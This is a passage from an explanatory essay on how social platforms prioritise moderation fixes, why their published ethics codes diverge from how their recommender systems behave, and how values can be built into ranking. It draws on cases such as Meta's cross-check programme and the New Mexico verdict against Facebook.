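If a company stays out of these disputes and lets the ranking run as usual, the ranking still affects who sees harmful material. According to the Reuters documents, people who click on scam adverts are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system personalises adverts to each user's interests. The people who are easiest to deceive may therefore see the most scam adverts. Once staff know this, leaving the system unchanged is a decision. In the formula, never acting means a threshold of 100%. C / (C + H) equals 100% only if H is zero, so a company that never acts is giving the harm no weight.

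Leaving a post alone is still different from demoting it for its opinions. A formula that ranks every post by predicted engagement applies equally to the left and the right, and it gives staff fewer chances to punish views they dislike. This is a good reason for a company to be cautious about intervening in politics, but a much weaker reason to leave scams alone.

A rule that applies to everyone can also favour people who learn to exploit it. X's weight on replies encourages people to write posts designed to attract them. According to Mick, X now labels such posts, and its code describes a rule that would demote them by giving them no credit for predicted replies, although one switch is missing from the public version and the rule may not be active yet.

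## Deciding whose problems are fixed first

Any rule for removing or demoting posts will produce mistakes, and a large service makes more of them than its staff can look into. In 2022 Meta was attempting about 100 million enforcement actions a day. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* points out that even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day. Someone has to decide which faults to fix first, and edge cases tend to wait because each one affects few people.

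### Five ways to order the queue

Companies usually mix several rules:

| Rule | Goes to the front | Tends to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users affected | A small annoyance for millions | A disaster for a few hundred |
| Severity | Threats to life | Minor problems that add up |
| Revenue | Problems of big advertisers and users in rich countries | Problems of people who bring in little money |
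| Legal risk | Faults that could lead to fines or lawsuits | Harm in places where victims can't easily sue |
| Press attention | Faults that journalists write about | Faults in countries that few journalists cover |

Each rule for ranking problems implies a judgment about whose harm counts. Ranking by the number of users affected counts everyone equally, however badly they are hurt, while ranking by revenue gives more weight to the problems of users who bring in more money.

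Press attention can be a useful guide to which problems to fix, since journalists often find serious faults that a company has missed, but it depends on where the journalists are. Sophie Zhang, a former Facebook data scientist quoted by Hirschfield (2021), said the company left a lot of harm alone because it was not "enough of a PR risk". Facebook acted quickly against political manipulation in the United States, Taiwan and Poland, but slowly or not at all in Afghanistan, Iraq and Mongolia.

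A company can also use the same word for different priority rules. Meta ranks rule-breaking posts by "severity", meaning harm to people, so hate speech comes ahead of spam. When it ranked prominent accounts for extra protection, "extremely high severity" referred to trouble for the company and marked accounts where a mistake might reach the chief executive.

### How an average can hide a minority

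Suppose a classifier checks a million posts a day and gets 2% of them wrong. Most of the posts are in one language, and 5% are in another:

| | Posts | Error rate | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large language | 950,000 | 1% | 9,500 |
| Small language | 50,000 | 21% | 10,500 |
| Both | 1,000,000 | 2% | 20,000 |

A team that sees only the bottom row will think the classifier works well, although it misjudges one in five posts in the small language. That language also accounts for more than half of all mistakes, so even a team that cared only about the total would want to look there first if it had the breakdown by language.

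Published figures often don't show who is affected. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongly removed content at less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram. That figure is global, and it divides mistakes by all posts, including the great majority that nobody flagged. People post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion would be 200 million wrongful removals. Meta also decided not to follow a recommendation, made about Israel and Palestine, to measure how much hateful content is aimed at each protected group, according to its *Israel Palestine HRDD Implementation update 2025* (2025).

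### What three rules would fix first

Now suppose the team has time for one of three projects. Project A would halve the error rate in the large language. Project B would cut the error rate in the small language from 21% to 13%. Project C would catch 200 threats of violence a day that the classifier now misses, all in the large language.

| Project | Mistakes avoided per day | Overall error afterwards | Small-language error afterwards |
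|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,750 | 1.5% | 21% |
| B | 4,000 | 1.6% | 13% |
| C | 200 | 2.0% | 21% |

A team will choose A if it wants the lowest average error, B if it wants the best result for the worst-off group, and C if it wants to fix the most severe problems first.

The first rule resembles utilitarian reasoning, which adds up everyone's benefits regardless of who receives them. However, a utilitarian would count a missed threat as far worse than a wrongly removed joke. The second is an extreme form of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The third fits rights-based reasoning, which holds that some claims, such as safety from violence, outweigh any number of smaller benefits to other people.

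All three rules have awkward consequences if a team follows them strictly. The first leaves the small language at 21% in order to prevent 750 mistakes a day. The second could keep engineers working for years on a language with 300 speakers. The third could leave no resources for any other project, because there is always another serious case.

The rules don't always conflict. If project B could bring the small language's error rate down to 11%, it would avoid 5,000 mistakes a day and win on the average as well. It is therefore worth estimating what each fix would achieve before debating which rule to follow.

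### Safety spending and languages at Facebook

In 2020 Facebook allocated 87% of its budget for developing misinformation-detection algorithms to the United States and 13% to the rest of the world, according to an internal document described in the NZ Herald. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021), citing The Atlantic, also gives 13%, but as a share of staff hours, so it is unclear what the figure measured. A Facebook spokesman told The New York Times in 2021 that the figures were incomplete because they left out the company's fact-checking partners, most of whom were abroad.

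The United States and Canada together had about 9% of Facebook's monthly users in 2022. If the 87% did describe the budget, Facebook was spending more than 60 times as much per user in the United States as elsewhere. That ratio overstates the gap in protection, because an algorithm that detects false claims in English also helps people in Nigeria and Australia, though it does much less for someone who reads only Burmese or Amharic.

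Other leaked documents show that Facebook had very few moderators for the Arabic dialects of Yemen, Libya and Saudi Arabia. In Afghanistan, where it had five million users, even the pages explaining how to report hate speech were mistranslated. Facebook's researchers had marked some of the neglected countries as high-risk.

Such gaps had already proved serious in Myanmar. Reuters reported in 2018 that in early 2015 only two people reviewing posts for Facebook could speak Burmese. In 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the country after years in which people had spread hatred of them on Facebook. In November 2018 the company accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence. Soldiers carried out the attacks, and nobody can say how many of them better moderation would have prevented, but Facebook needed staff who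 could read the posts in order to remove incitement.

When Ethiopia went to war two years after that admission, Facebook had not deployed some of its tools for detecting harmful posts in local languages there. In the autumn of 2021, Facebook posts identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, as Tigrayan and accused him of links to a rebel movement. Commenters urged others to act quickly. Three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from his university and shot him dead (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*).

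His son is suing Meta in Kenya, where contractors reviewed posts for Facebook at the time. Meta argued that the lawsuit belonged in an American court, but Kenya's High Court decided that it could hear the case. The judges have not yet ruled on the central claim, that Meta's algorithms amplified the hatred. A hearing about new evidence was due on 12 November 2026. The truce that ended the war had collapsed by then, so the quality of moderation in Ethiopia is urgent again.

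### What has changed since

Meta now routes Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. According to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta's newer AI systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier tools covered about 80 languages.

Coverage doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta was already using AI for half of its content review in June 2026 and planned to go much further. In November, employees told The Guardian that the systems handled nuance poorly, especially outside English, and that some teams had lost half their staff, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people "on average" and found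 10% more violations.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers misjudge 1% of posts in the large language and 8% in the small one, while the AI misjudges 0.7% and 10%. With the same 95/5 split, the AI would make about 14% fewer mistakes overall but 25% more in the small language. Meta could settle the matter by publishing separate results for each language.

Meta has also become more open about which violations it prioritizes. In its human rights report for 2025, Meta (2026) explains that its automated systems focus on illegal and high-severity material, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, and that it waits for users to report less severe violations before acting. This is a reasonable use of limited resources, but it works best for people who know how to complain and have someone to read the complaint. During a crisis, Meta may search for hateful posts without waiting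 for reports, as it did in Libya, so people in a tense country depend on Meta noticing the crisis in time.

### Extra review for prominent accounts

Priority rules also determine whose posts get extra review before removal. In 2013, Meta started a system, now called cross-check, to prevent wrongful removals of posts by important accounts. Meta usually removed an ordinary user's post once its normal systems flagged it, but a flagged post by someone on the cross-check list stayed up during as many as five successive reviews. The list had about 660,000 entries in October 2021, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. It included politicians, journalists, dissidents and, partly "to protect revenue", high-value advertisers.

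The Wall Street Journal revealed much of this in September 2021, and Meta then asked the Oversight Board for advice. In its December 2022 opinion, the Board found that cross-check seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights. It gave these figures for the United States and Canada:

| | Share from the United States and Canada |
|---|---|
| Monthly Facebook users | 9% |
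| Accounts and pages on the list | 20% |
| Posts reviewed through the list | 42% |

Meta earned about 12 times as much per user in those two countries as in Asia-Pacific. It had a team to make sure eligible government officials were on the list, but no systematic way to find the journalists and human rights defenders who needed protection.

Reviews took more than five days on average, and about 17 days for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. The flagged posts stayed up during that time, when they would get most of their views. The footballer Neymar, for example, posted a video with intimate images of another person without consent. An internal review found that people had viewed the video 56 million times before Meta took it down. Meta would normally have disabled an account for this, but it only removed the video.

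In 2021, Meta extended cross-check to ordinary users' posts that an algorithm had flagged as likely moderation mistakes. Reviewers found that 70% to 80% of the posts they checked had broken no rule. But they had to deal with the listed accounts first, so they never reached many of the ordinary users' posts, and Meta removed those after a few days.

Reviewers cleared between 30% and 90% of the flagged posts from listed accounts, depending on the period. When the rate was 30%, 100 reviews of listed accounts would have saved 30 innocent posts, while 100 reviews from the other queue would have saved 70 or more. The posts that nobody reviewed may have been less likely to be innocent, so the true gain from reviewing the other queue could have been smaller. Meta could argue that a celebrity's post matters to more people, which would support ranking posts by number of readers but wouldn't justify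 listing advertisers because they spend above a threshold.

In its response, Meta agreed to separate accounts listed for business reasons from those listed for human rights reasons "wherever possible". It also promised more reviewers who speak the relevant language. It refused to let users apply for the list, because people would try to abuse the process. Engadget's *Meta agrees to change VIP 'cross-check' program* reports that Meta also wouldn't reveal who was on the list.

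Cross-check was still running in 2025, when Meta consulted the Board about extending it to more users. Turner (2025) reports in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that the consultation led to more investment in a system that sends difficult cases to several reviewers and adopts the majority decision. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* credits Meta with addressing the bias in cross-check, but outsiders can't easily confirm this while the list is secret.

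### A new singer with a familiar name

Small creators have the same problem in other businesses. Suppose a folk singer releases her first song on a music service, which files it under a metal band that shares her name. The service recommends the song to the band's fans, who skip it, and the system counts the skips as evidence that people dislike it.

Suppose a musician with 40 listeners has a song filed under another artist. A team that ranks faults by the number of users affected will put hers near the bottom, and the fault itself stops her from gaining the listeners who would move it up. It affects one song among millions on the service, but it could end her career. If a member of staff can separate the two artists in ten minutes, a team that ranks faults by benefit per hour of work might fix hers early, provided it counts her interests as well as her listeners'.

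Sometimes a company sets an explicit cut-off. In 2024 Spotify stopped paying recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months and shared the money among the other tracks. It argued that these payments were a few cents a month for each track and often never reached the artist, because distributors set minimum withdrawals. The loss to each artist is tiny, but a singer whose song is recommended to the wrong listeners is more likely to stay below the cut-off.

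### The engineers' side

Engineers can fairly reply that every fix has drawbacks. When the Board asked for more than one employee to approve each new entry on the cross-check list, Meta objected that this would take staff away from urgent cases. Waiting for a reviewer who speaks the right language can also delay an urgent decision.

Small groups also provide little data to learn from. If one post in 1,000 contains a threat, the classifier in the earlier example receives 950 threats a day in the large language and 50 in the small one. But finding a problem takes much less data than fixing it. If staff check 200 random posts in the small language and find that the classifier got 21% of them wrong, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, which is easily small enough to tell 21% from 1%. A company can reasonably take longer to fix the classifier for a small language, but it has little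 excuse for not knowing about a gap this large.

Fixing one edge case can also break another. Suppose a word is an insult in one Arabic dialect and a kind of bread in another. Adding it to a filter catches 300 insults a day but also removes 500 posts about baking. The team could apply the filter only to the first dialect, but then it needs a dialect classifier, which will also make mistakes. After enough patches, nobody can predict what the next one will do, so declining to add another special case may protect more people than it disappoints.

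### What a priority rule should state openly

A company could combine the three approaches. For example, it could deal with threats to life first in every language, then reduce the error rate to at most three times the average in any language with over 100,000 users. It would spend the remaining time wherever an hour of work prevents the most mistakes, and use revenue only to break ties.

People could reasonably dispute every part of that rule, but they would know what they were disputing. To be defensible, a rule would have to state at least:

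- which harms count as severe, and whether harm to the company is among them;
- whether people who don't use the service count, such as someone whom a post falsely accuses;
- whether the company counts posts, people or groups when it adds up harm;
- what minimum every group gets, however small it is;
- how much revenue, legal risk and press attention can change the order.

Meta is right that publishing detailed criteria helps people abuse a system, which is a reason to keep some details private, such as which signals trigger extra review of an account. But disclosing how much weight revenue carries would be of little help to spammers. Meta would also have to disclose who loses. Under the example rule, a language with 90,000 users has no guaranteed standard of accuracy, and its speakers ought to be able to find that out before they need help.

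## Why published codes and working systems diverge

If a company published a priority rule that precise, outsiders could check whether it followed the rule. Most published codes are much vaguer, and critics often find that a recommender system does things its company's code seems to forbid. The company may have lied, as a New Mexico jury decided in September 2026 that Facebook had done repeatedly. But a system can also diverge from its code when everyone involved means well.

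### Codes written for people

Businesses first adopted codes of conduct in response to corruption and misconduct, according to *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues, 2020). Such a code governs what employees do, so it offers little guidance on a feed, which a model generates.

Engineers also decide less than a code addressed to them might suggest. Gogoll and colleagues give the example of a robot that cares for old people. Society decides whether such robots are acceptable, managers decide whether to build one and how to make money from it, and a project team decides what it should be able to do. A developer can still make sure that the robot's camera stores no video, to protect privacy, but she can't decide whether old people should have robot carers. Similarly, an engineer whose managers want more viewing time can choose how to raise it, and perhaps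 refuse some methods, but she doesn't set the aim.

Professional bodies have more ambitious codes. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest, wants computing professionals to reflect on the wider effects of their work and support the public good. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the ACM's code influences developers' decisions.

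Researchers gave a questionnaire to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, asking them to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was based on the ACM code of ethics, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. For each of 11 dilemmas, on subjects such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers, everyone then chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

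The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals responded to any of the 11 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a developer could take data home on a personal drive or stay late at work. Among professionals, 84% chose to stay late, whether or not they had seen the code of ethics.

This doesn't prove that codes are useless. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, a difference on a single dilemma had to be around 19 percentage points to stand out from chance, so a code could easily have changed the mind of one developer in ten without the study detecting it. The professionals did differ by 21 points on a question about intellectual property, but a gap that large can easily occur by chance on one of 11 dilemmas, and the students showed no sign of it. Both groups had also just read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured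 only what the code adds to a general reminder. Participants also only said what they would do, which is easier than doing it when a manager is waiting.

Knowing about a scandal may have had more influence. One dilemma resembled "Dieselgate", in which Volkswagen's software cut a car's pollution only when it detected an official test. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal would write such software, and the other students were significantly more willing. The students weren't randomly assigned to know about the scandal, so those 19 may have been more scrupulous to begin with.

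Researchers have repeatedly studied whether codes of ethics affect people's decisions. *Codes of ethics in IT* (2025) describes a randomised trial of a multimedia version of the ACM code with 225 IT students and professionals. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites several other studies to support the view that guidelines alone don't affect professionals' decisions. Results in other fields are mixed, and McNamara and colleagues list several experiments in which people with a code made fewer unethical choices. Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) cites a meta-analysis that may explain the mixed results. The meta-analysis found no discernible effect from merely having a code, but did find one where organisations enforced the code and made it part of their culture.

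### Principles without a measure

A company can't enforce a principle until someone has defined what counts as breaking it. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared published AI guidelines and found that they converged on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But the guidelines differed substantially on what these principles mean, why they matter and how to put them into practice.

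Mittelstadt thinks the agreement among published codes hides real disputes. People can reasonably hold different views of fairness that lead to different requirements, but these differences can go unnoticed until a team tries to build something. Suppose an image service promises "inclusion" and tests two rankings. Ranking A shows every range of skin tones near the top of 80% of searches but sends only 5% of views to photographers from minority groups. Ranking B shows the full range in only 60% of searches but sends those photographers 12% of views. The company could release either one and say it had kept its promise. Gogoll and colleagues warn that abstract codes encourage this kind of cherry-picking.

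An ethics specialist interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) recommended fairness tools to engineers, who asked him, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Such questions often had no clear answer.

Pinterest's skin-tone measure gave its engineers a figure they could act on, though it covered only part of what people might mean by inclusion.

In 2012, Pinterest followed Tumblr in announcing rules that separated posts promoting eating disorders from posts offering support. Gerrard and Thornham (2020), in *Content moderation*, later opened new accounts on Pinterest, Instagram and Tumblr and searched for ten eating-disorder keywords. On Pinterest, a search for "bonespo", a term for pictures that glorify protruding bones, still brought up images. The recommendations also mixed eating-disorder posts with fitness, diet plans, cosmetics and fashion.

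A few searches can't show how often this happened to ordinary users, but they suggest why a rule written in good faith can fail in a recommender system. The rule depends on a post's purpose, whereas the system selects posts that resemble each other or appeal to the same people. For example, a photograph that encourages starvation may look much like one that advertises leggings.

### What teams are rewarded for

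Product teams have to weigh even a well-defined principle against the metrics used to judge their quarterly performance. Ali and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mostly with people who worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. By their accounts, product teams were generally agreeable and said they wanted to help, but product managers controlled the time and resources and had launch dates to meet.

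The researchers call this "decoupling", meaning that a company adopts a policy in response to outside pressure but its daily work changes little. One interviewee, whom they call Dave, said that quarterly goals get in the way however much people want to do a good job. Early in his career, somebody told him that it would change everything if the chief executive made ethics or fairness one of the company's main metrics.

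Another, James, had interned at a company that depended on engagement. His team wanted to slow some things down on the platform to prevent harm. To persuade the company, the team had to show that doing nothing would lose more money than slowing down, and he never saw evidence strong enough to show this.

This standard of proof favours whichever side has the better data. Suppose slowing down viral posts would cost a company $2 million a year and prevent harm that would otherwise cost it between nothing and $10 million, with every figure in that range equally likely. On average the measure saves $5 million, so it is worth taking on financial grounds alone. But a manager who insists on proof will reject it, because nobody can prove that it saves more than $2 million. The cost shows up in an A/B test within weeks, while much of the harm may never appear in the company's data.

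Objecting can also damage a person's career. Dave had started the AI ethics work at his company, but he left because he expected to be the one who found a serious problem just before a launch, and he had no protection if he reported it. Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were also often the most committed to the work.

The researchers also spoke to a director, Siva, who had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said ethical issues rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also asked ten product managers at large firms whether their companies had a responsible AI team. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of such a team.

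These interviews can't show how common the problem is. The researchers approached more than 150 people, and many declined, often because of confidentiality agreements. Those who accepted may have been unusually frustrated or unusually free to talk. A few interviewees did describe companies that required reviews early in development, and they mostly approved of the reviews.

Later surveys are broader but less detailed. In 2024, researchers in Oslo surveyed 421 developers, and over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). This suggests that many developers would have liked a different result, though it doesn't show that anyone broke a code. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), which draws on a survey of 217 software practitioners, notes earlier findings that codes often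 lack guidance people can act on.

### Many hands and old promises

Sometimes a system conflicts with its published code even though no single decision does. Suppose a video service promises to give new creators a fair chance. One team chooses the sources of candidate videos, another trains the model, a third sets the weights and a fourth adds a spam filter. Each choice cuts new creators' views by 20%, which its team considers a tolerable side effect. Together, the four choices leave new creators with about 41% (0.8⁴) of the views they would otherwise have had, and perhaps no one is responsible for checking the combined effect.

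Mittelstadt observes that people can rarely trace a fault in such a system to one team member or action. Reorganisations make tracing faults even harder. James had three managers during a three-month internship, and he couldn't find out what earlier staff had tried.

A promise can also be true when it is made and become false later. LinkedIn updates its ranking models daily, whereas the ACM revised its code in 2018 for the first time since 1992. Suppose a company writes in January that it never recommends miracle cures, and a filter does remove them. In June an engineer adds a new source of videos that bypasses the filter. The January statement is now false, but the engineer hasn't read it and the lawyer who approved it doesn't know about the new source.

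### Why medicine's codes have more effect

Doctors also work in large organisations that need money, and their profession takes its codes seriously. Mittelstadt compares the two fields and finds four advantages that medicine has over AI development:

- Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to act in the patient's interest. Software companies owe their main duties to shareholders.
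- Medicine has had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, and it revised its standards after terrible failures, such as the Nazi experiments on prisoners.
- Hospitals and professional bodies have tested ways of turning principles into daily practice, including ethics committees that consider difficult cases.
- A doctor who breaks the rules can lose her licence. The ACM can expel a member, who can then go on writing software.

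The comparison explains why a technology company gives up so little by signing up to principles, but it is less clear that copying medicine would fix a feed. Even if Mittelstadt's proposal to license the developers of high-risk systems were adopted, someone would still have to decide how many likes a comment is worth. Because the licensed engineer may not have chosen the business model, Mittelstadt also wants an ethics of organisations, not only of professionals. Principles can still be useful as a standard to check against. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that companies audit their systems against their own declared principles before release.

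Legal accountability has also grown since 2019, partly because a company's public statements can be used against it in court.

### When a mismatch becomes a claim of deception

American states can use their laws against misleading consumers to sue a company for misleading statements about its product, without having to show that its ranking is bad for people. If two platforms ran identical feeds and only one had promised something different, only that one would face this kind of claim, though other laws might apply to both.

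New Mexico used its Unfair Practices Act against Meta. Hendricks (2026) reports in *Potential $219 billion penalty* that the jury considered public statements by Mark Zuckerberg, Sheryl Sandberg and other executives. The statements included promises about misinformation, hate speech, users' control of their data and the equal enforcement of community rules. In 2010, for example, Zuckerberg told users, "We do not and never will sell any of your information to anyone."

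On 25 September 2026 the jury sided with the state on 31 of 34 questions and found wilful violations in every category. It counted 43.9 million violations. The total is so large because on some counts the jury found one violation for each of the state's roughly 2.1 million residents. More than 18 million concerned Facebook's response to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained data from about 87 million profiles. That part of the case has little to do with ranking, but the promise of equal enforcement is more relevant, since the state argued that Facebook favoured certain accounts.

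In October the judge, Francis Mathew, ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. He cited 26 deceptive statements over more than 11 years and found that Facebook had continued to make promises after its own employees warned that it couldn't keep them (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). After Cambridge Analytica, Facebook vowed to tell users when apps misused their data, but it notified them about two apps out of thousands. The order also quotes a private email in which Zuckerberg wrote that people should have a chance to change their privacy settings, "but obviously don't encourage it".

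Meta disagrees with the verdict and has signalled it will appeal. Its lawyers called the evidence outdated and said New Mexico had found only one other data breach in five years. Meta also says it has a constitutional right to manage its platforms as it thinks best for its users. Jurors accepted part of its defence, finding that the state hadn't proved Facebook made false claims about removing harmful content, including Covid misinformation (Schuettler, 2026, *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*).

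Meta's lawyer argued that the jury had not found that any New Mexican "heard or saw these statements, or was harmed by them", as quoted in ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). It seems strange to count a violation for a resident who never used Facebook. But a public promise can affect people who never read it, for instance if it reassures journalists or persuades lawmakers to leave the company alone. An appeal court may have to decide whether that is enough to count as deception.

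The evidence about TikTok comes largely from lawsuits. The company says it is "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users" (Fortune, 2026). In a video unsealed in North Carolina's lawsuit, current and former employees raised concerns that the app's algorithm could harm young people's mental health (RNZ, August 2025). The state accuses TikTok of deceiving parents and children about the risks. Allyn and colleagues reported that material from Kentucky's lawsuit suggests TikTok promoted its screen-time tools although it expected them to have little effect. TikTok calls the quotations from that material misleading.

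| | Facebook in New Mexico | TikTok in North Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | False promises about data, harmful content and enforcement | False assurances about children's safety |
| Evidence | Public statements, internal warnings, executives' emails | Public statements, employees' recorded concerns |
| Status | Jury verdict and judge's order, with an appeal expected | Allegations |

Employees' worries alone don't show that a company's statement is false, because staff at any large firm disagree and some will be wrong. The evidence is stronger if it shows that the company's own research supported the worry and that whoever made the statement knew this at the time. A document from 2020 can't show that TikTok was insincere in 2026, because the company may have changed its practices in between.

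These cases may also encourage companies to avoid a $25 billion penalty by making fewer, vaguer promises rather than by keeping the ones they make. Courts often treat vague boasts as ordinary sales talk, so "we care about your safety" is legally safer than "we will tell you if an app misuses your data".

### The charge of hypocrisy

Many critics don't distinguish between these situations. Norring, a witness at a Senate hearing in May 2026, said that social media companies had for years denied designing addictive products, and that "none of that was true" (Norring (2026)). The testimony quoted a YouTube document about aspiring to create an "addictive" app and a Meta employee who wrote that child safety was "an explicit non-goal". Both phrases are damaging, but in product planning a non-goal is something a team has decided not to work on for now. The Meta phrase is about as bad as it sounds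 unless another team was responsible for child safety.

Working engineers make the charge too, usually with more sympathy for the people involved. In *When Codes of Conduct Clash with Code*, De Almeida describes debugging a recommendation algorithm and realising that he and his colleagues were writing moral judgements into it. He calls this "algorithmic hypocrisy", but attributes it to "unconscious moral debt" rather than bad actors. His example is Pinterest. He says its code of conduct promises inclusivity and diversity, but he found that searches for "beautiful black woman" and "beautiful white woman" gave very different results.

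The example is weaker than his general point, because two different searches ought to give different pictures. One would need to know whether the results for Black women were, say, less relevant or more stereotyped. If the debt really is unconscious, "hypocrisy" is the wrong word, because it means professing a standard without intending to live by it. An engineer who never noticed the conflict has been careless at worst.

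The gap between a code and a system can have at least four explanations, and different evidence points to each:

| Explanation | What happened | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Someone made a claim while knowing it was false | A warning that reached the speaker beforehand |
| Neglect | Nobody checked whether the claim was true | No measurements, nobody in charge, unanswered complaints |
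| Conflict of values | The company weighed two of its stated values and chose one | A record of the reasons from the time of the decision |
| Aspiration | The code describes an aim the company hasn't reached | A measure, a budget and some progress |

An investigator could start by checking whether any result could show a company's statement to be false. If none could, the statement is an aspiration or an advertisement, and the investigator can tell which by asking what the company measures and what it has spent. If the statement is specific, the investigator can find out what the speaker knew at the time and what the company did once it learned of the problem.

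In 2019 Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said the platform would block graphic self-harm content from searches, hashtags and recommendations. In September 2020, after a reporter got in touch, employees discussed how harmful content was appearing in Instagram's searches, according to court filings described in WCBM's *Landmark teen social media addiction trial unfolds as filings go public*. These facts are consistent with an honest promise and an inadequate filter. If Instagram had a reliable way of finding the failures and didn't use it, that would be neglect. If executives repeated the promise after learning that it was false, they lied, even if Mosseri had been sincere in 2019.

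By the judge's account, Facebook's promises about data had reached that last stage. A conflict of values poorly explains Facebook's handling of the apps, because failing to tell people that their data was misused advances neither free speech nor users' control. It explains some decisions about borderline posts much better, since removing a false claim can also silence a legitimate argument.

But companies can abuse that explanation, since almost any decision serves some value on the list. One way to check for this is to look at many decisions together. Suppose a company chooses free expression over safety in ten cases where the safer option would have reduced use, and safety over free expression in ten cases where advertisers had complained. The company may have a respectable reason for each decision, but revenue predicts all twenty, while each value predicts only ten.

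The explanation can also differ between people at the same company. The writer of a safety page may believe what it says, while an engineer knows that the filter is failing and assumes that somebody has told the writer. Neither has lied. A manager who received the engineer's report and still approved the page unchanged bears much more responsibility.

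## Ways to make the choices explicit and checkable

A manager in that position could claim that she never realised the failing filter made the safety page false. Her claim is hard to disprove if nobody wrote down what the filter had to do for the page's promise to be true. Companies can avoid this problem by recording how they turn each promise into a measure and a ranking rule, and by letting outsiders check the result.

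### From a value to a ranking

The 2024 synthesis by Stray and colleagues describes how large platforms build a value into a recommender system. Its example is a news service that wants readers to understand political views other than their own. The team would:

1. Name the value, here diversity, and find out how earlier attempts to promote it went wrong. Some people respond to opposing views by rejecting them more firmly.
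2. Define it. The example uses "productive" diversity, meaning disagreement that is ultimately constructive.
3. Choose a measure. Raters look at sample lists and answer a question such as "Does this set of articles include constructive contributions from multiple perspectives?" A model then learns to predict their answers.
4. Put the prediction into the ranking. Diversity is a property of a whole list, so the system has to score sets of articles, which takes more computing than scoring them one by one.
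5. Test the change, and negotiate with other teams if engagement or another metric falls.
6. Set a guardrail so that later changes don't undo the improvement, and keep checking whether readers are in fact becoming more tolerant.

The team could then publish the trade-off. For example, it could say that it accepts up to 1% fewer clicks if raters judge 10% more of its lists to be diverse. Readers would learn how much engagement the service will give up for diversity, which is rarely clear from a page of principles.

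This method makes the definition explicit, because anyone can read the raters' question and dispute it. The question doesn't show why the service chose diversity over, say, better local news. Stray and colleagues begin after someone has made that choice, and they say that how to make it fairly is a major open problem.

A measure can also favour one group without anyone noticing. If the team treats reading time as evidence that people value an article, the measure will overstate how well the service suits older readers, because a 75-year-old who spends four minutes on an article may be no more interested than a 25-year-old who spends two. Publishers may also game a measure, for example by adding a token quotation from the other side once they learn that raters reward "multiple perspectives".

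### How the BBC tried to measure its mission

The BBC's Royal Charter sets the broadcaster's values by requiring it to "inform, educate and entertain" and to serve all audiences impartially. In 2023 the BBC's recommendation team was trying to turn this mission into something engineers could use, but found no established set of metrics that captured it.

The team relied instead on editors, who put together difficult test material, including political, legal and distressing stories. Data scientists ran it through a prototype, and editors scored the recommendations on a scale designed for the purpose and added comments. The data scientists then adjusted the model or wrote extra rules until the scores reached a set threshold. The new recommender had to stay above a quality threshold for several consecutive weeks before the public saw it.

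After release, though, the BBC judged its recommenders by their click rate, an approach the team itself called naive. Suppose two recommenders pass the editors' test, and readers click on 5% of the first one's suggestions and 6% of the second's. The second would look better even if readers learned more from the first.

The team also had no good solution for universality, the BBC's duty to serve everyone in the United Kingdom. Unlike a commercial service, the BBC can't concentrate on people who are easy to please.

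The editors' scores made explicit whether they judged a recommender good enough to release, but not how much weight "educate" had against "entertain". Sweden's public broadcaster comes a little closer to doing that because, according to Stray and colleagues, it asks editors to rate each story's importance, public service value and lifespan, and a colleague can question each number.

### Training on what users say

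Other companies now also use the method behind YouTube's predicted star ratings. Every day, Meta asks randomly chosen viewers of Reels, its short videos, to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they just saw matches their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how engineers trained a small model to predict these ratings and added its output to the ranking formula. The formula modestly boosts videos with a high predicted match and demotes those with a low one.

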